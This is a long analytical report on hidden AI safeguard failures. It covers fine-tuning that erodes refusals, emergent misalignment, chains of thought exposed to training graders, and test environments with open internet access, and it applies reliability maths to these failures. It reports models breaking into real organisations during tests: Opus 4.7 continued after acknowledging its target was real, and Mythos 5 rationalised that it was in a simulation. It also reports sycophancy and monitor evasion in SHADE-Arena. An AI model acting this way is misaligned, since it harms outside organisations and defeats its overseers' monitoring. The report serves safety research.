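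The choice of safety test also matters. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested a publicly available version of Llama-2-7b-Chat that others had fine-tuned on medical text. It answered none of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, so a developer who used only those requests would have found nothing wrong. But it answered 18% when the testers manipulated how it generated text and left out the usual chat format, and it failed 31% of the time against requests with an optimised string of extra characters. The comparison doesn't include the original chat model, so it doesn't show how much of this weakness came from the medical training.

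### How much the effect varies

Both main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, with very different results. The model answered 75% of harmful requests after training on 100 general examples in one experiment, and 8% after training on thousands of maths problems in the other. The studies used different data and different judges, which is probably why the model before fine-tuning scored 6.2% in one and 1.5% in the other. Guo and colleagues also used a higher learning rate, so each training step changed the weights more. This may explain why general knowledge declined in their full fine-tuning runs but not in Zhang and colleagues' runs.

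Even repeated runs with the same settings give different results. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, five times for each combination, changing only the random seed that sets details such as the order of the examples. Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of 440 unsafe requests that the models fulfilled in every case, but in the most extreme case that share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another.

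Researchers choose the fine-tuning recipes in laboratory experiments, so the resulting models may not represent the ones people download. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited small public models derived from Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They scored each model on several abilities from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and compared it with the official instruction-following version. The table shows the change in points for both groups and for four individual models.

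| Model | Safety | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 8 Llama derivatives | −4.9 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Mean of 4 Qwen derivatives | +0.7 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

The average loss of safety is much smaller than in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, and some models became safer. The averages include one Llama model that never had the official safety training, another whose maker had removed its refusals, and a Qwen model trained on harmful data. Without these three models, the Llama group lost 3.3 points on average and the Qwen group gained 1.8. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained the most, but it also refused far more harmless requests. Such refusals correspond to a safe failure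 in a plant, and users would soon complain about them.

Results for medical models are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several with the general models they came from and found consistent safety improvements in UltraMedical, but losses in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. A model's field of use is therefore a poor guide to whether fine-tuning preserved its refusals.

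The training method may matter more than the subject. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) examined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes its own answers and is rewarded when an automatic check, such as a test of its code, confirms them. On five safety benchmarks, models trained this way on maths and coding kept their safeguards, and some improved. An experiment by Fraser and colleagues suggests a possible reason. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers instead of the human-written ones. It lost far less safety, and with Dolly it was slightly safer after one pass. Training on text the model might have written anyway probably changes its behaviour less.

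### Why refusals are easy to disturb

One explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of what a model computes. At each layer, a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average the activations for many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

refusal direction = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

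Researchers then check that the direction controls refusals. Adding it to the activations for a harmless prompt should make the model refuse, and removing it should suppress refusals. If one direction controls refusals, a small change to it can affect the model's answers to many kinds of dangerous request.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same concentration in gradients, which determine how each training step changes the weights. In their three models, ten directions accounted for 85–90% of the gradient that strengthens refusals, compared with 32–48% for the maths and code gradients. The refusal gradient often pointed partly against the maths and code gradients, so a step that improved the model's maths could weaken its refusals.

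Opposed gradients do not fully explain the loss of safety training, because leaving out the examples that conflict most with safety usually reduces the loss but does not prevent it. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on 100-example subsets. The model answered 6% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 76% after training on a random subset, and 53% after training on the least conflicting examples chosen by one selection method. Across two selection methods and three versions of Llama, the least conflicting examples did less damage in five of six comparisons and more in the other.

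Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disturbs routing, their term for the last steps that turn recognition into a refusal. When they decoded the model's intermediate layers, the signal for a refusal still grew towards the end, but the signal for complying had become stronger. In the final layer, the weights that refusals depend on also became 11 times as sensitive to small changes, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. Part of this increase may only reflect that refusals had become less likely, which tends to raise the sensitivity measure.

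In another test, copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because hardly any computation follows the final layer. Copying its activations therefore copies nearly the whole decision, wherever in the model the damage occurred.

The ease of recovery supports the routing account better. Starting the model's answer with an apology, without changing any weights, reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 60% to 2% in the Llama version with the most extra safety training, and from 86% to 35% in the version with 256 extra examples. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the share back to zero, and a model that had forgotten which requests were dangerous could hardly have relearned it from so few.

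Other results don't fit a simple version of these explanations. Han and Takahashi compared the refusal direction before and after fine-tuning, using a measure that equals 1 when the direction is unchanged. The measure ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the Llama derivatives, but it was only weakly related to how much they had deteriorated overall. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), whose *SafeTune* software library is for auditing and repairing fine-tuned models, also cite evidence that the weight changes behind safety and capability can't be cleanly separated.

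Overlap between the task data and the earlier safety data may also contribute. Das and colleagues cite work by Hsiung and colleagues in which fine-tuning weakened safety faster when the two kinds of data resembled each other. This is compatible with the finding that training on a model's own answers does little damage, because the two studies concern different kinds of similarity. New answers to questions that resemble the safety data could overwrite refusals, while answers the model would have given anyway require little change to the model.

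No known mechanism lets developers predict how much a particular fine-tuning job will weaken refusals. They can lower the risk by training fewer weights or choosing a different method, but they still have to measure the result.

### Emergent misalignment

Some narrow training does more than reduce a model's refusals. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful and hostile answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) notes that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user said it was for teaching.

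A model that has lost refusals gives a harmful answer when someone makes a dangerous request, whereas a model with emergent misalignment may give one when a user asks for everyday advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore treats the two as related but distinct failures. The training data usually differ as well. Harmless data can weaken refusals, but the standard demonstrations of emergent misalignment use harmful data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice.

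Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, showed this effect in Gemma3-4B, a Google model that handles both images and text. They trained it on photographs of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers, then tested it on unrelated questions. Another model rated the worst of three answers to each question from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more harmful content. The average rose from 1.4 to 71 on questions about ordinary images, and reached 41 on text-only questions. A version with far fewer trainable weights scored 39 on image questions but 1.2 on text-only questions, about the same as the untouched model's score on image questions, so a developer who tested only with text would have passed it. The paper reports the 39 as 39.12 and gives the same figure for a different training mixture, so one of the two may be a mistake.

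Emergent misalignment is less consistent than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, and larger models were more susceptible. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training makes misaligned models behave well again. Most of this rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

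The cause of emergent misalignment remains in dispute. Giordani argues that narrow training wears away the earlier safety training, so that the model's original behaviour returns. He gave three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a sentence in which an AI wishes to kill dangerous people. The version with safety training gave the sentence a very low probability, while the version from before that training and the misaligned version gave it much higher probabilities that were similar to each other. In contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes the effect to a persona that the model could already represent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the activations test questions produced before fine-tuning helped predict how badly the model would answer them afterwards, which offers some support for an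 origin before the narrow training.

Erosion of safety training alone does not easily explain why different training data produce different kinds of misbehaviour. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, earlier work found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations. If both had only returned to how they behaved before safety training, their faults should have been more alike.

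### Repairs and their costs

Developers can protect refusals before, during or after fine-tuning. The original developer can do this before anyone else adapts the model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests a form of safety training that aims for weights whose safety score changes little when later training alters them. In Mistral and Qwen models, this method preserved more of the safety score during fine-tuning on Alpaca.

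Other methods work during fine-tuning, often by adding safety examples to the customer's data. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can apply these methods itself. Zhang and colleagues compared four of them on Llama-3.1-8B using the code data.

| Method | Harmful requests answered after 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Mixing safety examples into the data | 20.0% | 38.5% |
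| Alternating between safety data and task data | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| Safety examples with a secret trigger, which the operator adds to each prompt | 12.6% | 28.9% |
| Limiting changes to the first words of an answer | 10.8% | 25.0% |

All four methods reduced the loss of safety, but none stopped it from growing. Such methods also need carefully chosen settings. *AsFT* (2025) found that two defences based on added data worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates. Its own method, which restricts weight changes to directions that do little harm to safety, worked over a wider range. Das and colleagues used a similar restriction with LoRA and reported up to 50% less deterioration in safety without a loss of task performance.

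Zhang and colleagues' own method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), checks every training step. It computes the task gradient from the customer's data and a safety gradient from a single example of a refusal. If the two don't conflict, the step goes ahead unchanged. If they do, SPF finds the main directions of the safety gradient, U, and removes them from the task gradient G:

new gradient = G − UUᵀG

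About ten directions are enough, so the extra computation is small. After five passes on the code data, Llama answered none of the harmful requests and scored 98.0% on the task, compared with 98.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Across the six combinations of model and task, the task score fell by at most half a percentage point.

Mistral answered 24% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning but only 2% after maths training with SPF, which is surprising because the method is meant only to preserve refusals. The improvement might come from training steps that happen to favour safety, which SPF keeps. Or the model might have become more likely to refuse requests in general, which scores for maths, code and general knowledge wouldn't measure.

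Using LoRA is a simpler precaution. In Guo and colleagues' runs, it preserved both refusals and general knowledge better than full fine-tuning did, but the protection weakened as the training data grew.

A short round of safety training after fine-tuning may be enough to restore a model's refusals. Guo and colleagues did this with 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 harmless ones. Most general scores stayed nearly unchanged, although one Llama version lost 10.6 points on BoolQ. The brief training takes little effort, partly because the safety examples can be general ones.

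Other repairs edit the weights directly, without further training. Seth and colleagues estimate that such a patch takes seconds, compared with hours for repeating the fine-tuning under a safety constraint. Chhabra and colleagues take the refusal direction r from the original model and strengthen it in the fine-tuned one. If h is the output of part of a layer, the edited model produces:

h′ = h + βr

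The amount β depends on how closely h resembles the model's usual response to harmful prompts, so the edit should have little effect on harmless ones. When a simpler version strengthened the direction for all prompts, the medical Llama-2's failure rate on requests with optimised extra characters fell from 31% to 4%, but its failure rate on another test rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. The original model's direction worked better than one taken from the fine-tuned model, which suggests that fine-tuning had made the direction less distinct but had not made the original one useless.

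Han and Takahashi built a patch that works for any model derived from the same original. Finding the direction takes a minute or two on a single older graphics processor. The patch raised the Llama derivatives' average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points those models had lost, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. Safety also improved for the Qwen derivatives, but over-refusal and general ability worsened more. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch withstands attackers who adapt to it.

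Emergent misalignment needs its own remedies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually learn the intended task before they become misaligned. Stopping training between those two points avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Developers who can't inspect the model partway through can instead lower the learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Gulati and Raval tried training the model further on harmless examples and correcting its activations while it runs. Both methods reduced the misbehaviour substantially, but neither eliminated it.

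A repair that reduces misbehaviour can also make the rest harder to detect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues of three mitigations that developers use in production. Misbehaviour became rarer overall, but some of it now appeared only in particular contexts, including ones that looked harmless. Someone who tested the model without those contexts would wrongly conclude that the repair was complete.

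### Comparison with a dangerous undetected failure

The loss of a model's refusals is hard to notice in ordinary use. A bank's customers rarely ask for dangerous instructions, so answering their questions well doesn't show whether the model would still refuse such a request. In some ways this fault is harder to detect than a stuck valve, because an accident reveals that the valve failed to close, whereas someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model has no reason to report it.

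Only a test designed to detect the loss of safety training will reveal it. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained scored higher on maths, code and general knowledge but refused less often. Even a safety test can miss the fault if it covers too few kinds of request, as with the medical version of Llama-2. A valve test has a similar gap if it checks travel but not leakage.

But the loss is usually partial. A valve that has stuck open fails on every demand until someone repairs it. After five passes of code training, Llama-3.1-8B still refused more than 70% of the harmful requests, and it may have refused some kinds far more reliably than others. Fine-tuning made the model more likely to fail on any given demand, so it can't be recorded simply as working or failed.

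The failure rate λ describes faults that arise at random, at moments nobody can observe. A model's weights, however, change only when someone changes them, so the developer knows when refusals could have weakened and can test them before putting the model into service. But a company that downloads a model fine-tuned by someone else may not know what the training involved or whether anyone checked the refusals afterwards.

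## Hidden safeguard failures at AI companies

Developers know when fine-tuning could have changed a model's refusals, but mistakes in the software around the model are harder to date because nobody notices making them. Between April 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed faults that their own checks had missed. Some lasted days and others months. In the most serious cases, AI models broke into the computers of real organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection.

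### Reasoning visible to the training reward

Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the model writes its plans down. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another AI model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer can see the reasoning and gives a lower score for a stated plan to cheat, the model could learn to cheat without stating the plan. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the scorer.

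This separation failed at Anthropic. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a technical error that let the reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in far fewer episodes.

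Anthropic described the larger error without saying when it began or how anyone found it. The error persisted through the training of three models, and Anthropic disclosed it on 7 April 2026, but those facts aren't enough to calculate a dead time. If training taught a model to leave things out of its reasoning, the model would keep doing so after the code was corrected, for as long as it stayed in use. A later model could also pick up the habit, because developers train new models partly on text from old ones. Anthropic acknowledges a chain of this kind, which goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

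Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. When a program only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total, the reasoning may have no influence on the score. But in some cases the exposed text went to preference models, AI models that estimate how highly a person would rate an answer, and the reasoning could have affected their scores.

Two of its tests are relevant to the question. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which suggests that Mythos Preview has slightly more control over what its reasoning mentions. A more capable model might have improved this way even without any error. In the other test, paraphrasing the model's reasoning did not make its mathematics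 worse, so the exact wording probably did not contain hidden useful information, at least on those problems.

Anthropic put the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It could say this despite the error because it already considered reading a model's reasoning an unreliable way to detect harmful intentions, and it also relied on other evidence. It conceded that the mistakes it had found in its training and monitoring showed too little rigour for more capable models. Its public description of the error includes no specific change to prevent another.

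OpenAI disclosed a similar fault in May 2026. In some training runs, the graders, AI models that score each episode, had access to the reasoning. OpenAI found this by building a system to detect such exposure automatically and running it over past training. The system is also the main change, since it should catch a recurrence. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined OpenAI's evidence on whether the exposure had done harm (CoT stands for chain of thought and RL for reinforcement learning). OpenAI had shown a draft to Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might misbehave. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected. The review doesn't give a start date for the fault, so its dead time is unknown too.

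OpenAI concluded that exposing the models' reasoning to graders during training probably had no substantial effect. A grader that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. A score for how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

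Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. It still doubts the comparison's sensitivity, because two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, which would hide a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. A 1% effect on 1.5% of episodes is small, but the training run was very large. If it involved ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words), as Redwood guesses, 1.5 billion of them could still be affected.

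Redwood gives an example of damage that both of OpenAI's checks would miss. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only in those episodes. That would be 1.5 episodes in 100,000 overall. (The review gives ten times as many, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model might then learn never to mention such goals, while its other reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed this or some other worrying admission.

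OpenAI had also deliberately applied training pressure to properties of models' reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and the reasoning did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI tried, but said that rare admissions of bad intent might change at a different speed under training. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but Redwood said the post would still not convince a reader who suspected the company of selecting favorable evidence.

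Redwood's wider criticism is of both companies' procedures. If a developer can't be confident that its training went to plan, it can't rely on safety assessments that assume it did. Redwood expects such errors to become more likely as companies hand over more development work to AI systems, which may overlook problems that nobody checks for. It also warns against concentrating on this one fault. Ordinary training on a model's answers and training on the output of earlier models can also change its reasoning, and either might matter more than a small accidental exposure.

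### Test environments with an open connection

Before releasing a model, AI companies measure how well it can attack computer systems. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine on a test network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. To see the model's full ability, the developer switches off the classifiers and monitoring that would normally block an attack. The developer then relies on isolation from the internet to keep the attack inside the test.

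On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from such an environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's response, a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six runs.

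Unlike OpenAI's models, these did not need to break out, because some machines in the exercises had a live internet connection. Irregular, a security company that builds test environments for several AI developers, had supplied the exercises. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was live even though, according to the prompt, the model had no internet access. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

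The review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic found it in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic published a longer assessment of all four incidents on 9 September.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet examined in depth |
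| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data | Acknowledged that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials taken from one of them | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |

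The earliest incident in the first review happened in April, so it stayed hidden for 12 to 16 weeks. The one found in August had happened in January, at least six months earlier. These are the dates when a model used the open connection, and the misconfiguration could be older. If one misconfiguration caused all four incidents, the affected environments lacked effective isolation for nearly six months or more, from January at the latest until Anthropic stopped the evaluations on 23 July. Neither company has published when the connection first opened.

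Seven successful break-ins did not reveal the fault, because they harmed outsiders who didn't notice. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the intrusions. Security systems at PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had uploaded its package, automatically removed the package after about an hour, but this did not alert the people running the test.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is not a probability of failure on demand. Most of those runs may never have tried to reach an outside system, and the six include only attempts that ended in a serious break-in. In an environment with an open connection, isolation would have failed nearly every time a run tried to reach an outside system.

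Reviews of old transcripts, like proof tests, have imperfect coverage. The July review used an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access, but it left out the set that contained the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training episodes and evaluations unrelated to cyber attacks. A first scan looked for signs of an internet connection, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The July review had found six of the seven runs identified by the wider search, though the wider search could have missed some as well.

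#### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that its models had reached the public internet during one of Irregular's exercises. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that in one run, a model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Opus 4.7 did something very similar. In *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Griffin and Metz cite an unnamed person familiar with the matter who said OpenAI's models had been taking the same evaluation as Anthropic's.

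A similar case at Meta became public a day later. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a vulnerability in an outside company's service, and Meta learned of this only when Irregular told it. Irregular said in a statement to Gold (2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*) that this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed, and that no model had broken out of a sandbox or used a sophisticated attack. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model had also changed the outside company's internal systems. The first accounts did not date the break-in, so it is unknown how long the failure stayed hidden.

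Three developers had therefore relied on one supplier's set-up, so its error was a common-cause failure across companies that test their models separately. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the affair as a problem in the supply of evaluations more than a series of model failures. A source who spoke to Gold blamed growing complexity, because more capable models need more elaborate tests, which leave more room for set-up mistakes.

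#### The dispute over the models' part

Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend). It argued that the models had been told they were offline and had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

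Anthropic changed its mind after reading the models' reasoning more closely, analysing their internal activations and running resampling experiments. In these experiments, researchers edited the evidence in the original transcript, restarted a model from some point in it and checked whether the model's actions changed. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but continued to attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the run without the earlier context were also much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

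By contrast, Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model's decision to stop had seemed the most reassuring result in July. But the model kept attacking in most repeats of the test, so the original stop may have been luck.

*The Next Web* concluded that the environment accidentally misled the models and they believed it. That describes the internal model for most of its run, but it fits Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 poorly. Opus 4.7 stated that its target was a real company. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then reasoned its way back to the opposite conclusion.

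The two explanations are compatible, because two safeguards failed on the same demands. The models' ordinary safety training should have stopped them from attacking real organisations, and the network should have made such attacks impossible. Closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic says, but it would also have left the weakness in the models undiscovered for longer. None of Anthropic's tests before release had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with an exercise that had no solution inside the test network.

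One possible remedy lies outside the model. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), Kok Tin Gan, head of the security firm NyxLab, says the task is increasingly to govern what authority an AI agent has and which of its actions need approval. He expects more incidents of this kind.

#### Changes after the incidents

Anthropic identified several measures that could have exposed the fault sooner, including checking every route to the internet before an evaluation started. That check would have been a simple proof test of the isolation, since it only requires someone to try to connect from inside. Anthropic has since hardened its environments, extended its monitoring, and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. Irregular said it was writing a paper on containment.

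Anthropic also built new tests of the models' behaviour. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the 30% rate may be a poor guide to their behaviour on real systems.

New monitors also had mixed results on the old transcripts. Live monitors that can block an action caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that review the chain of thought afterwards caught the other incidents but missed Mythos 5's, because they too accepted its conclusion that nothing was real. Protecting the chain of thought from the training reward would not prevent this kind of miss, since a monitor can have access to a model's full reasoning and still accept a false conclusion.

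METR is investigating all four incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement's first term is eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR's report of 5 November 2026 on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from this investigation, as *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express notes.

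### Faults that users noticed

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. The safeguard was OpenAI's pre-release testing, which the update had passed. Standard tests and trials with a small share of users gave good results, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. A few expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results.

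Users began posting examples almost immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the scores were good. In this case the start date is known because the update introduced the fault.

A quality problem at Anthropic later that year took longer to resolve. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three separate infrastructure faults between early August and early September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected poorer responses more often than it should have. Internal checks did not catch the faults promptly. Anthropic located them only after many users had complained, and they were hard to diagnose because the symptoms differed between platforms and models.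 The company promised more sensitive tests and continuous monitoring.

No safeguard failed in that second case, as far as anyone has reported, but it is a useful comparison. Paying customers could see the fault and complained about it in public, yet it lasted about a month. Ordinary users can't see an open network connection in a test environment, so they wouldn't complain about it.

### How the hidden periods ended

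The table shows what is known about each fault. Minimum durations run from the first known incident, so a fault may have existed for longer.

| Fault | Earliest known date | Hidden for | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: reasoning visible to reward code | Unknown | Unknown | Not stated |
| OpenAI: reasoning visible to graders | Unknown | Unknown | A new scan of past training |
| Anthropic: open connection, first three incidents | April 2026 | At least 12 weeks | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
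| Anthropic: open connection, fourth incident | January 2026 | At least 6 months | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| Meta: open connection | Unknown | Unknown | A notice from Irregular |
| OpenAI: sycophantic GPT-4o | Late April 2025 | Days | Users' complaints |
| Anthropic: poorer answers | Early August 2025 | About a month | Users' complaints |

No test repeated on a fixed schedule is known to have found the fault in any of these cases. OpenAI's scan of past training comes closest, because it looked for one specific fault and the company can run it again. But it was the first scan of its kind, so it could only find what had already accumulated.

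Anthropic's review was also a deliberate search, but its timing depended on OpenAI publicly disclosing that its models had attacked Hugging Face in July. If the attack or the disclosure had happened in October instead, the April incidents might have stayed hidden for another three months while more evaluations ran over the open connection. Anthropic found the January incident even more accidentally, when it was collecting material for an outside investigator and came across transcripts that its own search had left out.

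At Buncefield, the date when contractors fitted the switch at least set an upper limit on how long it had been disabled. Three of the seven faults in the table have no published start date, and the open connection at Anthropic has only a latest possible start date. A company could often use its own records to find and publish the date of the code or network settings change that introduced the fault.

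Averaging the known periods would give a misleading figure. The table includes only faults that someone has found and a company has chosen to disclose, and faults that surface quickly are more likely to be in it. Those still hidden have no end date yet and would raise the average. Mandatory reporting could reduce the bias from companies not disclosing faults. It would not help with faults that nobody has found, because a duty to report begins only when the company knows about a fault, as The Next Web points out.

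## Whether the calculation holds for AI safeguards

A company that knew how long each of its safeguards had been out of action could calculate a PFDavg for them. Engineers developed that measure for valves and switches, and it suits equipment that either works or doesn't, fails at a constant rate, and meets demands unrelated to its condition. The accident rates calculated for frequent demands are also valid only if somebody notices when the safeguard misses one. AI safeguards don't quite meet any of these conditions. In some cases an extra term corrects the calculation, but in others the error is large enough to make the result misleading.

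### Partly working safeguards

In the simplest model, a valve fails on every demand if it is stuck and on none if it is sound. But even a classifier without a fault lets some dangerous requests through, because its training did not teach it to recognise them all. Each such miss is a failure on demand, but there is no broken part to repair.

Peter Ladkin analyzes this difference for ordinary software in *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*. He treats each demand as a Bernoulli trial in which the program gives the wrong response with a constant probability p. PFDavg, by contrast, is an average over time. To compare the two, he divides the ways a demand at time t can go wrong into two cases. Either the program is unavailable at t, or it is available and gives a wrong result.

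He then averages both over the interval between tests. The first contributes the share of time the program is unavailable. The second can occur only at the instants when demands arrive, and a finite number of instants has zero duration, so its average over time is exactly zero and software errors add nothing to PFDavg.

PFDavg is the wrong measure for software errors, because the second term would be zero even for a program that got every answer wrong. The notes in IEC 61508 conflict with Ladkin's result, because they count failures caused by a demand as part of PFDavg. The disagreement is about what it means to be unable to perform a safety function. If performing it means responding correctly, a classifier that misses 2% of dangerous requests is unable to perform on 2% of demands. In *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, Ladkin replies that performing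 a function unsuccessfully is different from not performing it. Either reading works as long as the engineer counts both kinds of failure somewhere.

Software can also be unavailable in the ordinary sense, for instance while it restarts or is stuck in a loop, and any demand that arrives then fails. Ladkin therefore describes a program as two processes, one that fails with probability p when the program is ready and one that fails with probability 1 when it isn't. If each demand occupies the program for T₁ and the program then needs T₂ to reset, n demands make it unavailable for n(T₁ + T₂). A filter that checks one request at a time and needs two seconds for each would be busy for 2.3% of a day with 1,000 requests. If the product lets other requests through unchecked while the filter is busy, that period is dead time, and running several copies of the filter removes most of it.

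A model that has lost only some of its refusals is between Ladkin's two cases. Replacing his probability of 1 with a smaller number extends his description to partial damage:

probability of failure on a demand = p₀(1 − U) + p₁U

Here p₀ is the probability that the intact safeguard fails on a given demand, p₁ is the same probability for the degraded safeguard, and U is the fraction of time the safeguard is degraded. For the simple valve, p₀ is 0 and p₁ is 1, so the result is U, the ordinary PFDavg. If there are several degraded states, each contributes its failure probability multiplied by the fraction of time the safeguard spends in it.

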